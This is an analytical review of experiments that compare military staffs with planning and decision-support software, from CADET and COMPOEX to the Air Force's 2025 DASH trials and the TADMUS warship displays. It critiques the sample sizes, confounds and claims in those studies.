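Kott and colleagues also found that the more often staff members conferred, the less accurate their picture of the enemy was. The researchers suggest that conferring took the staff's attention away from the battle. But a staff also has more to discuss when a battle is confusing, so the confusion may have caused both the discussion and the errors.

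### Software agents as teammates

The R-CAST software, developed at Pennsylvania State University, is based on the psychologist Gary Klein's theory that experts under time pressure usually recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and do what worked then. It stores experiences, each made up of cues, an expectation about what will happen next, and an action. One experience, for example, applies when two crowds are close together. Its expectation is that they will move closer, and its action is to raise an alert. If the crowds move apart, the software cancels the response. This check guards against the kind of fixation that Kott and colleagues saw in the RAID staffs, as long as someone has specified the right expectation.

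In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*, Fan, McNeese and colleagues tested R-CAST in a simulated city with roadside bombs, crowds and insurgents. An intelligence officer sorts incoming reports, looks up missing facts and alerts the operations officer, who decides which threat to deal with and which of the team's nine squads and one bomb disposal unit to send.

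Ten teams consisted of two people. In the other ten, one software agent did all the intelligence work and a second advised a human operations officer. The advisory agent coloured threats by priority, showed how many units each required, suggested which to send, and marked important buildings nearby. Most participants were student officer cadets. Four were sergeants, who formed two of the all-human teams and did not get the best results.

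Every team played nine ten-minute scenarios, for 180 runs in all. New reports arrived every 15, 10 or 5 seconds, and six, nine or twelve threats were active at once. On the main performance index, the teams with agents averaged 4.1 and the all-human teams 3.3. The index is hard to interpret because the formula as printed would lower a team's score for handling more threats of the same kind. Averaged over the nine scenarios, teams with agents captured 75% of insurgents, compared with 59% for the all-human teams, and removed 25% of bombs, compared with 16%. For crowds, the shares handled were close, at 17% and 15%.

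Before sending units, the operations officer was also supposed to mark any important buildings near the target. This secondary task tested whether the officer was still paying attention to the possible effects of an operation. The results in the table are averages over the three reporting speeds.

| Threats active at once | Insurgents captured, all-human | Insurgents captured, with agents | Missed-attention rate, all-human | Missed-attention rate, with agents |
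|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65% | 82% | 48% | 31% |
| 9 | 56% | 74% | 61% | 26% |
| 12 | 55% | 67% | 54% | 38% |

One person with two agents did better than two people, which is a clearer result than RAID's lead over a staff. But the experiment both automated the intelligence role and gave the operations officer an adviser, and either change might account for most of the gain. Some of the advice was also very simple. Teams with agents saw a column showing how many units each threat required, which was blank for all-human teams, but a printed card could have supplied much of that information.

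The software also faced an easier opponent than RAID did. Crowds and insurgents followed routes that the experimenters had scripted, so no enemy could learn the agents' habits and exploit them. The agents' knowledge came from experts who had helped to design the task. In an earlier R-CAST experiment, Fan, Sun and Sun ran the all-human teams first and then built expert behaviour they had observed into the agents. Software tailored this closely to one task may do much worse on another.

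When the number of threats rose from nine to twelve, the missed-attention rate fell in the all-human teams but rose from 26% to 38% in the teams with agents. Fan and colleagues believe the operations officers had come to rely too much on the software. The advisory agent worked from the latest report without allowing for how far a target might have moved since, and the officers did not know this. People without an agent had to judge the movement themselves, which partly made up for the delay since the last report. The explanation is plausible, but Fan and colleagues do not report how often officers accepted a wrong recommendation.

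## Expert grading of plans made by people and by software

A RAID wargame took two hours and a crew of operators and referees to produce one score. Other experimenters have tested planning software with less time and fewer people by giving people and software the same problem and asking experienced officers to grade the plans, ideally without telling them where each plan came from. The plans are not played out, so battlefield luck cannot affect the grade, and several officers can grade the same plan.

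### From a sketch to a schedule

The most detailed study of this kind is of the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which its developers began building in 1996 and later tested for the US Army. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) explain how it works in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*. Unlike RAID, which Kott later managed, CADET makes plans before the fight and for much larger forces, either a brigade or a division (which may have 12,000 soldiers).

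The commander provides a sketch map and a short written statement, for example that a task force will attack along a certain route to finish off an enemy battalion. The map and statement together contain two to 20 broad tasks. A staff of three or four normally spends two to eight hours turning these into a synchronization matrix, a grid with time periods across the top and functions such as supply, intelligence and manoeuvre down the side. CADET fills in the grid with up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds.

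The program plans in small steps. Its rules break a few broad tasks into 10 to 20 more detailed ones. It then gives each new task a unit and a time, finds a route, and estimates losses, fuel and ammunition before expanding the next few tasks. It has to work these out together because they depend on one another. A longer route may hide a unit from the enemy but delay its arrival, and a few minutes can decide which side gets there first. When the program cannot make everything fit, it marks the conflict and continues, so an officer can look at the whole plan and either fix the problem or accept the risk.

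CADET forecasts the enemy's behaviour with action-reaction-counteraction, a method that Army staffs also use by hand. For example, when one unit advances through the lines of another, both are vulnerable to artillery, so a rule checks for enemy guns within range and, if it finds any, adds an enemy barrage to the schedule. The barrage triggers another rule, which assigns one friendly unit to locate the guns and another to fire back. The chain stops there because the developers found that longer chains only added detail about events too uncertain to plan for.

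RAID searched many possible moves and replies, whereas CADET applies its rules to produce a single answer. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent enemy might avoid the reaction CADET predicts, which would make a large part of the plan wrong.

### Nine judges and twenty packages

The grading study used five planning problems from past Army exercises. All were brigade-sized attacks for which the original sketches and handwritten grids had survived, though in a few cases the experimenters had to reconstruct the written statement. They ran CADET on the same sketches, so the study compared only how well people and software filled in the details of an idea a person had already come up with.

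A retired Army officer, standing in for the user, reviewed CADET's plans for about 20 minutes each and changed or deleted no more than 2 to 3% of the entries, or at most 10 to 15 in a plan with 500. Nobody graded the unedited versions, so the study can't show how much those changes mattered, and even one of them may have removed an error that would have ruined the plan.

The experimenters then made two versions of each plan. They typed each of the officers' grids twice, once as written and once with standard terms and correct spelling to make it look computer-generated. They left one copy of each CADET grid unchanged and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to the other. This produced 20 packages. Nine judges, most of them serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each received four packages at random, each from a different scenario. They graded each plan from 1 to 10 for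 correctness and for completeness, and compared it with the plans they usually saw. The instructions defined 5 as typical of current practice.

Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) report in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* that CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the officers' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. CADET's plans scored higher in two of the five scenarios, lower in two and the same in one. With only about 18 evaluations of each set of plans, the experiment could have missed a real difference of a full point.

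The disguises appeared to affect the grades more than the source of the plan did. Kott and colleagues give the averages for the two undisguised sets, and the overall results imply approximate averages for the other two.

| Average grade | Looked handmade | Looked machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' plans | 3.9 | about 5.0 |
| CADET's plans | about 4.0 | 4.4 |

The tidier version scored higher in both rows. Correcting the spelling and terminology of the officers' plans, without changing their content, raised their average by about a point. With so few grades this could be chance, but it is a reason to distrust the comparison of undisguised plans, where CADET scored 4.4 and the officers 3.9, because CADET's plans were neater. Among the plans that looked machine-made, the officers' scored higher than CADET's.

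It is also odd that real Army plans scored below 5, the grade for typical Army plans. The exercises may have produced poor work, or the judges may remember typical work as better than it is. In both cases, the grades are more useful for comparing human and software plans than for deciding whether either kind was good enough.

Some judges strongly disliked the length of CADET's grids. Their comments suggest that they thought staff officers had wasted time on needless detail. If so, the blinding worked on these judges, but they were partly grading how they imagined the officers had worked.

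The result for speed is much firmer. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 hours of one person's time, nearly all of it spent on review, while each officers' plan took about 16 person-hours. Kott and colleagues describe the difference as almost two orders of magnitude, though it is a factor of 40. The saving in elapsed time was smaller, because the four or five officers worked in parallel. They took three or four hours, and CADET and its reviewer took 22 minutes. Nobody had recorded the officers' hours, so the 16 is an estimate by people who knew such exercises. The 0.4 leaves out the time to enter the sketch into CADET, on the grounds that a modern headquarters would receive it in digital form. Even if entering the sketch took an hour, CADET would have reduced labour more than tenfold.

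### Two teams at Fort Leavenworth

An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, ran a more realistic test, in which officers used the software themselves. Two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, worked through the whole planning process. One team used traditional methods and the other a set of decision aids that included CADET. Kott and colleagues report that the plans were of comparable quality and that the team with the aids finished much faster, but they give no grades or times.

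This design includes the effort of learning and operating the software, which the grading study largely left out. But with only one team on each side, a difference between the two groups of officers could not be told apart from an effect of the software.

The laboratory mainly wanted to know whether such aids would make officers plan by the book and so become predictable. The observers saw no sign of this. Kott and colleagues suggest that the aids could even encourage originality, because officers who can plan quickly have time to try unusual ideas. That is plausible, but one team that didn't become more rigid is weak evidence for it.

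### Assumptions that judges and software share

Some of the planners CADET's developers interviewed had raised the same worry, that an enemy would learn to predict plans made by a computer. The grading study was supposed to address this. But the judges graded feasibility, completeness and quality relative to normal practice, and a predictable plan can score well on all three.

Experienced officers can find some kinds of fault by reading a plan. Ground and colleagues list common errors in plans made by hand: leaving units idle, relying on support that is out of range, and giving the same unit too much to do. CADET checks for such errors automatically, and an officer with a map can check for them too. Officers can also apply three of the five tests in NATO doctrine this way: feasibility, completeness and difference from the alternatives. But whether the plan would accomplish the mission, and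 whether the gain would justify the losses, depend on what the enemy does, so officers can only make an informed guess about them.

CADET's developers built the same sort of guesses into the program. They started with a published formula for estimating battle losses, found that its results didn't match what users expected, and adjusted it until it agreed with panels of officers. Users probably trusted the estimates more as a result. But a judge with a similar background would find the estimates realistic even if the panels had been wrong.

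The same problem affects forecasts of the enemy. CADET plans for artillery duels in the standard way, with friendly guns firing back when the enemy's guns fire. Ground and colleagues mention that US forces have sometimes opened fire to provoke such a reply, so that they could destroy the guns that made it. An enemy could do the same to a unit following CADET's plan, because the prompt return fire would expose the unit's guns. A judge might well have given the plan credit for including that return fire.

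A good grade therefore means that experienced officers would accept the plan as competent staff work. This is useful because a commander is unlikely to use software whose plans the staff would reject. Testing whether the plan would have succeeded requires carrying it out against an opponent who is free to respond.

### Planning in a two-week sprint

In 2025, the US Air Force compared people and software in three Las Vegas experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force divides battle management into a series of steps, and each experiment focused on one. Software teams had about two weeks to build a tool for that step and try it with military crews.

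The first round involved American and Canadian operators. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, the Air Force said an initial analysis showed that people with the tools had dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, and that the machines made errors about as often as people did.

The task in the second round, in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced plans 400 times as fast. Claude added that some of the software's plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting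 Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes one of his examples, a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. In some DASH experiments the software could not account for the weather because the Air Force had not given it any weather data. An officer quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* said that a person would have considered the weather automatically.

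The official account is more favourable to the software. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is compatible with what Claude said if some of the people's plans were also bad.

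Software that is as accurate as human planners can still leave the commander with more work. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, as with the tool Henley mentions, each problem would have about 90 faulty solutions. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 300 would need two and a half hours to check them all. In practice the officer would look at only a few and depend on the software to rank good ones first. The eight seconds cover only generating the plans, whereas the CADET study's 22 minutes include an officer's review.

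Henley also explains that the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, but Claude's figures compare people with the software's own output. The figures don't show how long crews using the software took to settle on a plan they were willing to carry out, or how often those plans were valid.

### The best tool against the average person

In the third round, in September 2025, software tools and crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to find courses of action for a wide range of problems, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a Navy ship adrift without power. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". Software could produce plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same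 standard.

The 97% is the score of the best of six companies' tools, or of seven if the Air Force's own team is included, while the 48% describes people in general. The highest of several scores usually overstates how good the winner is, because it is partly due to luck. If six tools each had a true rate of 48%, the same as the people, and graders scored 20 plans from each, the best tool's score would average about 62%. With 200 plans from each, it would average about 52%.

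Luck of this kind can't explain a score of 97%, so the winning tool very probably did outperform the people on these problems. But the result is weak evidence about AI planning tools in general, since the other five could have scored 90% or 40%. A buyer who intends to use only the best tool may not care about the rest, but should still choose it using one set of problems and measure its performance on another. Comparing the best tool with the best crew would also be fairer.

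The winning tool also had a great deal of human help. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said the tool's developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written material for the software. The "under a minute" excludes the time this took. The omission would hardly matter if an air force could prepare its data once and reuse them for months, but in a crisis that brought new documents every day, preparing them could take longer than the planning.

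Ohlund designed the test to be difficult for the people. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to solve the problems within an hour, under deliberate pressure, using unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data. Ohlund said they often forgot or misremembered the 20 or so pages of briefing material, which the software had also received. Such situations occur in war, and a tool that copes with them is valuable. But the 48% measures how these people did on unfamiliar problems, and trained specialists might have done much better.

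The largest gap in the evidence is how the plans were scored. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains who judged the plans, what standard the judges applied, or whether they knew which plans came from software. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) defines a viable plan roughly as one that could work within constraints such as fuel and the available forces. If that is right, the score mainly reflects whether a plan respected the facts in the briefing. A computer that retains every number has an advantage there, but it might have none in judging what an enemy would do.

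Richards and Arrington warn readers about the prepared data and the experiment's short duration, but they don't mention that the 97% was the best of several scores or that the people were working outside their training. The Air Force has been more cautious than one would expect from the headline figures. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that producing courses of action was only one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Ground and colleagues had used almost the same phrase about CADET.

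### Tests in 2026

The Air Force continued the series in 2026 with MASH, a larger experiment in which crews used several AI tools together. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes another DASH round, which the Air Force announced in September, in which a Space Force officer led a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers. The findings reported from that round concern workload and a quicker way of buying software. Neither experiment's findings settle the questions about the 97%.

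Other tests have looked at mission analysis, an early stage of planning in which a staff works out what its orders require and what might stand in the way. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 students did this by the Army's standard methods, with minimal help from AI, while two other students used AI agents they had built on a commercial data platform. The second group was much smaller, but its members knew exactly how their agents worked, and officers given finished software would not. The time spent building the agents would also have to be subtracted from the labor saved, unless a staff could reuse them for many later missions.

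A bigger claim concerns Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme that uses software from Scale AI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported at the programme's launch that the software would take over routine staff work, help to draft plans and run wargames of different courses of action. In October, *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, repeated a statement that teams using the software had completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, and that their work was as good or better. It attributed the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization", and the same item promoted a Scale AI eBook. The organisation does not appear to have published a report, so for now the figure is best treated as the vendor's claim.

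The test could still be a good one, because control groups and a check on quality are what such a comparison needs, and 36% is a modest claim beside a 400-fold one. But the advertisement for the eBook, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the 36% to all strategic and operational planning time. If mission analysis takes up a third of that time, cutting it by 36% shortens planning by only 12%. If "36% faster" means that teams did 36% more work per hour, the time for mission analysis itself fell by only about 26%.

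## Planning exercises with simulated societies

Officials who plan an intervention in a troubled country have to judge how its government, economy and people will respond over several years. They also come from agencies that see the country differently. Kott, Hansberger and colleagues explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (2015) that the US Department of Defense plans an operation as a timed sequence of activities, while the State Department and the aid agency USAID plan it as a budget divided among standard types of project. One agency may track casualties and another food production per head, although each agency's actions affect the other's results.

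In 2004 DARPA and US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed joint doctrine and training for the armed services, began work on software for this kind of planning. The programme became known as COMPOEX (Conflict Modeling, Planning and Outcomes Experimentation). It let planners try out a plan on a simulated country.

### How the simulation worked

Modellers first diagrammed the country's political, social and military groups as networks, and its economy, infrastructure and information as flows. They turned the diagrams into working models by adapting parts from a library, and joined the models into one simulation. A run without any intervention gave a baseline, which might show stagnant growth, more corruption and spreading unrest.

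Planners next entered their own actions on a timetable. For an aid project, they specified its start date, duration, and funding source, and which region and industry would receive the money. The software ran the plan and estimated how the country would change. One screen listed events that crossed a preset threshold, and another showed which variables had driven a change. Planners could run the security plan alone and then together with the aid and governance plans, to see whether one undid another.

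Kott and Morse (2016) write in *The Role of PMESII Modeling in a Continuous Cycle of Anticipation* that such tools can track hundreds of political, economic and social variables week by week over many years, which even a large team of analysts could not do in a practical amount of time. Because COMPOEX forecast years ahead rather than half an hour like RAID, it had to rely on theories about how societies work.

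### The experiments of 2006 and 2007

| Experiment | Length | People | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006, finding the effects of a plan | Two weeks | 9 senior leaders, 30 staff and support personnel | A control group with conventional tools |
| January 2007, visual displays | One week | 10 staff, 10 support personnel | A mainly military team against a mainly civilian one |
| March 2007, the planning timetable | Three days | 10 retired leaders | A team with traditional tools |
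| October 2007, a plan for Afghanistan | Two weeks | 25 participants | A working staff with the same mission |

In the first experiment, teams planned operations such as preventing a civil war or rebuilding a country after one. Two teams used different versions of the software, and all the teams worked through three scenarios independently. The control group named between 10 and 44 possible unfavourable effects of a plan, depending on the scenario, while teams with the software identified up to 313 significant effects.

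The comparison matches the control group's full range against the software teams' highest count, and "unfavourable" effects against "significant" ones. More importantly, the counts do not show how many of the listed effects would really have occurred. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 35 of the control group's 44 effects would have occurred, and 31 of the software team's 313. The longer list would then contain fewer real dangers, along with 282 false ones to sort through. The evaluators did not score the quality of the teams' solutions, and nobody carried out the plans, so the true figures could be like these or far more favourable to the software. A long list may still be useful if it includes one disaster that everyone had overlooked.

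In the second experiment, less experienced planners who used the displays answered questions about the situation as well as more experienced ones did. Kott and colleagues do not report how either group would have done without the displays. The mainly military team delivered its reports on schedule, while the mainly civilian team spent most of its time examining the problem from different angles and did not finish. As in the Fort Leavenworth test, one team of each kind is too few to separate differences between teams from an effect of the software.

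The third experiment found the planning timetable at least as effective as traditional tools, with no increase in workload.

### Planning for Afghanistan

Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber (2014) describe the last experiment much more fully in *A Human-Centered C2 Assessment of Model and Simulation Enhanced Planning Tools*. After a week of training, eight senior mentors and 17 planners spent a week planning how to make the Afghanistan region more stable. They formed groups for security, governance and reconstruction, then merged the groups' plans. Their plan was hypothetical, but a working military staff was using conventional methods to plan for the same operation.

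According to Kott and colleagues, the participants examined over 400 actions in less than ten days and combined 12 effects in a single plan, whereas the comparison staff examined 150 actions and developed five effects in more than two months. (An "effect" here is a result the planners wanted, not an unwelcome consequence.)

The figure of 150 is misleading as a count of the actions the staff considered. Hansberger and colleagues explain that it was the size of a "starter kit" of actions, which the staff used with slight modifications. They also give different figures for the software team, with 592 actions and ten effects in the final plan.

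Comparing ten effects with the staff's five is fairer, but the participants had two weeks set aside for the exercise, and the evaluators do not report how many hours the staff spent. The evaluators calculate that the participants spent 62.5 working hours per effect by dividing 1,000 hours among 16 effects, six of which the participants had only started. Counting only the ten effects in the plan gives 100 hours each, or 200 if a training week of the same length is included.

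The software's advantage seems to have been even larger in preparation time. Ten people spent about 600 hours building the models, and specialists on Afghanistan contributed another 145. The comparison staff's ten people spent about 8,000 hours on a database and a network of important people, places and things. But 8,000 hours is exactly what ten people would work in five months at 160 hours a month, so it looks like an estimate based on the number of staff. The modellers' 600 hours, by contrast, come to about 60 hours a person over three and a half months. That figure also appears to leave out the time spent building the library of parts the modellers used. The software may well have saved time, but a tenfold saving is hard to believe on this evidence.

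### Closer to an expert, and moderately trusting

To measure understanding, the evaluators asked participants how closely pairs of concepts were related, such as the Afghan government and drug lords. A program turned the ratings into a network, which the evaluators compared with the network of a former special adviser to the US embassy in Kabul. The similarity nearly doubled over nine days, but the published scores are all below 0.3, and identical networks would score 1.

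The comparison staff scored about the same as the participants did at the start, but the evaluators measured the staff only once, beforehand, so nobody knows whether the staff would have improved as much in nine days. The participants also spent those days discussing Afghanistan with one another, so Hansberger and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

Using one expert as the standard is also a problem. When the programme brought specialists together earlier in 2007, they disagreed about the underlying causes of the conflict, and the modellers built a version of the simulation for each of two views. A specialist who held the opposite view from the adviser's might have concluded that the participants' understanding got worse. The participants also gave one of their lowest ratings to the statement that their plan contained more than one branch to allow for different theories, although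 having two versions should have encouraged them to prepare for either theory being wrong.

The participants' trust in the models stayed near the middle of a seven-point scale. Kott and colleagues take this to mean that the participants neither over-trusted nor distrusted the models. But the experiment did not measure how good the models were, and moderate trust would be too much if they were usually wrong. The mentors' trust rose slightly during the exercise while the planners' fell, and it would be useful to know which group's judgment of the software was becoming more accurate.

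### Exploring and predicting

The participants agreed much more strongly that the models helped them explore the situation than that the models had predictive value. Their average answer on predictive value was neutral. The evaluators welcomed this result because they regarded the models as a way to develop explanations.

Exploration still involves prediction when planners use it to choose between plans. If they prefer one plan because the simulated country has less unrest under it, they are relying on the simulation to be right about that difference. The model can be much less accurate if they use it only to find questions worth considering, since even a wrong estimate can prompt someone to ask about food prices.

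Kott and Morse describe five ways in which planners used such estimates. A planner may agree with an estimate and gain extra detail, or may disagree at first but be persuaded after tracing how the model produced it. Others reject an estimate but notice an effect they had not considered, or discover an unspoken assumption while explaining why they disagree. Some end up with a better argument for their original view. The model is useful in all five cases, including those in which it is wrong, so its usefulness does not show that it is accurate. Accuracy matters most when the model changes a planner's mind, because a wrong estimate could replace a correct judgement.

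If the main benefit is better discussion, it may come from building the model rather than from running the simulation. *Challenges in Computational Social Modeling and Simulation for National Security Decision-Making* (McNamara, Trucano and Gieseler, 2011) reports on a workshop of social scientists, physical scientists and modellers. The participants concluded, among other things, that building a model forces people to state their assumptions and find the gaps in their knowledge, and that this may be more valuable than the finished model. The COMPOEX experiments did not separate the effect of building a model from the effect of using it. An experiment could do so by having two teams draw the same diagrams with the same specialists, then giving only one of them a working simulation.

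The National Research Council's *Modeling Sociocultural Behavior* (2011) summarises another workshop, where the consultant Jessica Glicken Turnley proposed a middle position. Turnley did not believe that a model would ever predict for a commander what would follow from attacking a village or handing out soccer balls there, but thought it could describe a "possibility space", a range of futures and how probable they are. This is a more modest claim than a single prediction, but researchers could still test it by counting, over many cases, how often the outcome fell inside the range. They would also have to check the range's width, since a range from civil war to steady growth will nearly always include the outcome but will help nobody choose.

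### Checking a model of a society

COMPOEX was unusually well suited to a check against events because it produced weekly figures for a real country. DARPA could have stored the October 2007 runs, entered what governments actually did over the next two years, and compared the results with what happened. Neither Kott and colleagues nor Hansberger and colleagues report such a comparison.

The National Academies' *Recommendations for Military-Sponsored Modeling Research* reported in 2008 that the field had no widely accepted methods for validating models of organisations and societies. It recommended judging each model by its usefulness for a stated purpose, with criteria set in advance and military users as the final judges. This would be better than having no criteria, but users, like CADET's judges, may share the developers' mistaken assumptions. Several people at the workshop that McNamara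 and colleagues describe thought such models were being oversold as predictive, and one said that military and intelligence clients rarely specify what they expect from a model.

In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008), General James Mattis ordered Joint Forces Command, the co-sponsor of COMPOEX, to stop using "effects-based operations", the planning approach that COMPOEX supported. Mattis, who led the command, accepted that planners could trace the effects of an attack on a closed system such as a power grid, but wrote that for societies and their leaders "no amount of technology or training will enable us to accurately predict reactions". Much of his evidence concerns other problems, such as Israeli officers who could not understand the doctrine's terminology in the 2006 war in Lebanon. He does not mention COMPOEX or cite a test of any simulation.

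The order also covered system-of-systems analysis, which Mattis considered cumbersome. The comparison staff in the Afghanistan exercise specialised in this method, and their own command gave it up a year later. Planning faster than that staff may therefore be weaker evidence for COMPOEX than it first appears. *Maligned and misunderstood*, in Armed Forces Journal, replied to Mattis that the practice he criticised had departed from the original concept. That may be true, but understanding the doctrine better would not make forecasts of societies more accurate.

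In the later *Ground Truth*, DARPA acknowledges that little is known about how accurate social science models are, and describes a programme to find out. Four teams built artificial societies with hidden rules. Research teams then collected data from these societies and tried to explain how they worked, predict what would happen next, and recommend policies. Because the builders knew the rules, they could run each society forward and see which research teams were right.

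By the programme's scoring, the two main research teams never found more than 27% of the causal links in any world. Their predictions were acceptable for 4% to 75% of the questions and their policies for 25% to 100%, depending on the team, the world and the phase. The world most like COMPOEX's, a state with an insurgency and food shortages, has no scores for prediction or policy because of a problem with the simulation's results.

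Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022) describe one of these teams in *Does big data serve policy?*. The team wrongly assumed that variables with familiar names would behave as they do in real life. It had more success when separate groups tried competing methods, and it found that imperfect knowledge of a simulated world could be enough for a robust prediction. Graziul and colleagues also argue that social scientists get published by demonstrating new causes, while policymakers mostly need to know the important ones, which are often less surprising. Modellers who build a simulated country from published theories could inherit this bias toward new causes.

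The artificial worlds were easier than a real country in some ways. Their rules did not depend on who was studying them, and in the last phase the researchers received all the data. But the researchers could not rely on knowledge of history and culture, which misled them in the simulations but might have helped them in Afghanistan.

### Replanning as events unfold

Kott and Morse accept that these models are unreliable and suggest borrowing an engineering technique called model predictive control. Planners use the model to look far ahead, say 18 months, and choose the plan with the best estimated results. They follow it for only three months, then reassess the situation, correct the model if it has gone wrong, and make a new 18-month plan. This reduces the time in which an error in the model can do damage.

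This helps only if planners can tell what has happened. Kott and Morse warn that reports from a country in crisis are often incomplete, contradictory or deliberately distorted. Three months is also too short to show whether, for example, a court reform is working, so planners may repeat a mistake several times before they can see it. The international mission in Kosovo, which began in 1999, used a similar approach without simulation, planning three to five months at a time within a three-year plan. Its managers thought models could have helped, but the frequent reviews may have mattered more.

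In 2009 a US government organisation used COMPOEX and several other models to plan for a friendly country facing a possible insurgency. Teams played the intervening governments, their opponents and the local population over ten simulated years. In each phase, the modellers ran the teams' plans through the models and gave the estimates to a panel of experts, who decided what would happen and could overrule the software. If the experts' decisions differed greatly from the software's estimates, the modellers could adjust the models before the next phase.

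In the game, the models were corrected by expert opinion, not by events as they would be in an actual intervention. They could therefore come to agree with a panel without becoming more accurate, as could CADET's loss estimates. Kott and Morse report that the organisers met their objectives, but describe no comparison group. A second panel that judged the same plans without seeing the models' estimates would have shown whether the estimates changed the experts' minds.

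## Simulator studies with professional operators

The planners in the Afghanistan exercise had days to think about a forecast, but a ship's captain or an air traffic controller may have less than a minute. Whether a display helps at that speed depends partly on habits that only people who do the job have. Researchers therefore put trained staff in a simulator of their workplace and give them similar emergencies with and without an aid. The researchers know where every simulated aircraft is, so they can check what the operators noticed, and they can stage attacks and near-collisions that nobody would arrange in real life.

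The main drawback of studying professional operators is small samples, because experts are scarce and their time is expensive. If eight teams each work once with an aid and once without, the average difference has to be about 1.2 times its standard deviation across teams for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 90 teams, a difference a quarter as large would give the same chance. Researchers who want more participants often have to accept less experienced ones. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, divided equally among four levels of support, the highest of which included AI advice. The participants had training in chemical engineering, but their average age was 25 and only some knew how control rooms work.

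### A display for warships near a crowded coast

The US Navy began its programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes them as opposite errors. In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless, and 37 of the crew died. In 1988 the commander of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing everyone aboard.

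The programme's first tests used the Navy's standard equipment. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that experienced officers mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first impression of an aircraft for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later.

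The researchers then built a prototype display from data the ship already had. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes its panels. For a selected aircraft, one panel plotted height and distance over time, along with the area from which the aircraft could, at worst, release its weapons. Another showed the earliest and latest moments at which each planned response, such as jamming, would work, with a pointer that moved as the aircraft approached. A third classified the aircraft as a threat or a non-threat and listed the evidence on both sides and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. Most of this information describes the present, but the weapon areas and response times are short-term forecasts.

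Eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tested the prototype in a simulated combat centre. Each team played four scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft and ships, two with the standard displays alone and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

| Measure | Effect of adding the prototype |
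|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings to other craft and radar illumination | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of messages about critical contacts | No significant difference |

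The result for contacts is the most convincing. The researchers asked the two officers at set times which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. The advantage disappeared late in the scenarios, possibly because the dangerous contacts were by then obvious to everyone. Spotting one early is still useful because it gives an officer more ways to respond.

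The actions are harder to interpret. The rules of engagement called for warnings, so more warnings would have looked like better performance. The number did not change, and some experts argued that a commander who understood the situation well might reasonably avoid provoking a doubtful contact. They may be right, but then almost any number of warnings could have counted in the display's favour. Morrison and colleagues also do not report how many harmless aircraft the teams fired on. More defensive action against real threats would help to prevent another attack like the one on the Stark, but without that count nobody can tell whether the display made a mistaken shootdown like the Vincennes's more or less likely.

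According to the abstract, teams with the display sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation. The results section instead reports a significant drop in messages passing on sensor data, and no overall difference in clarification messages. The test for that drop also treats two results from each of eight teams as 16 separate comparisons, although results from the same team are likely to be similar. The officers liked the display, rating its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, and were attending to it in 66% of the observers' minute-by-minute checks.

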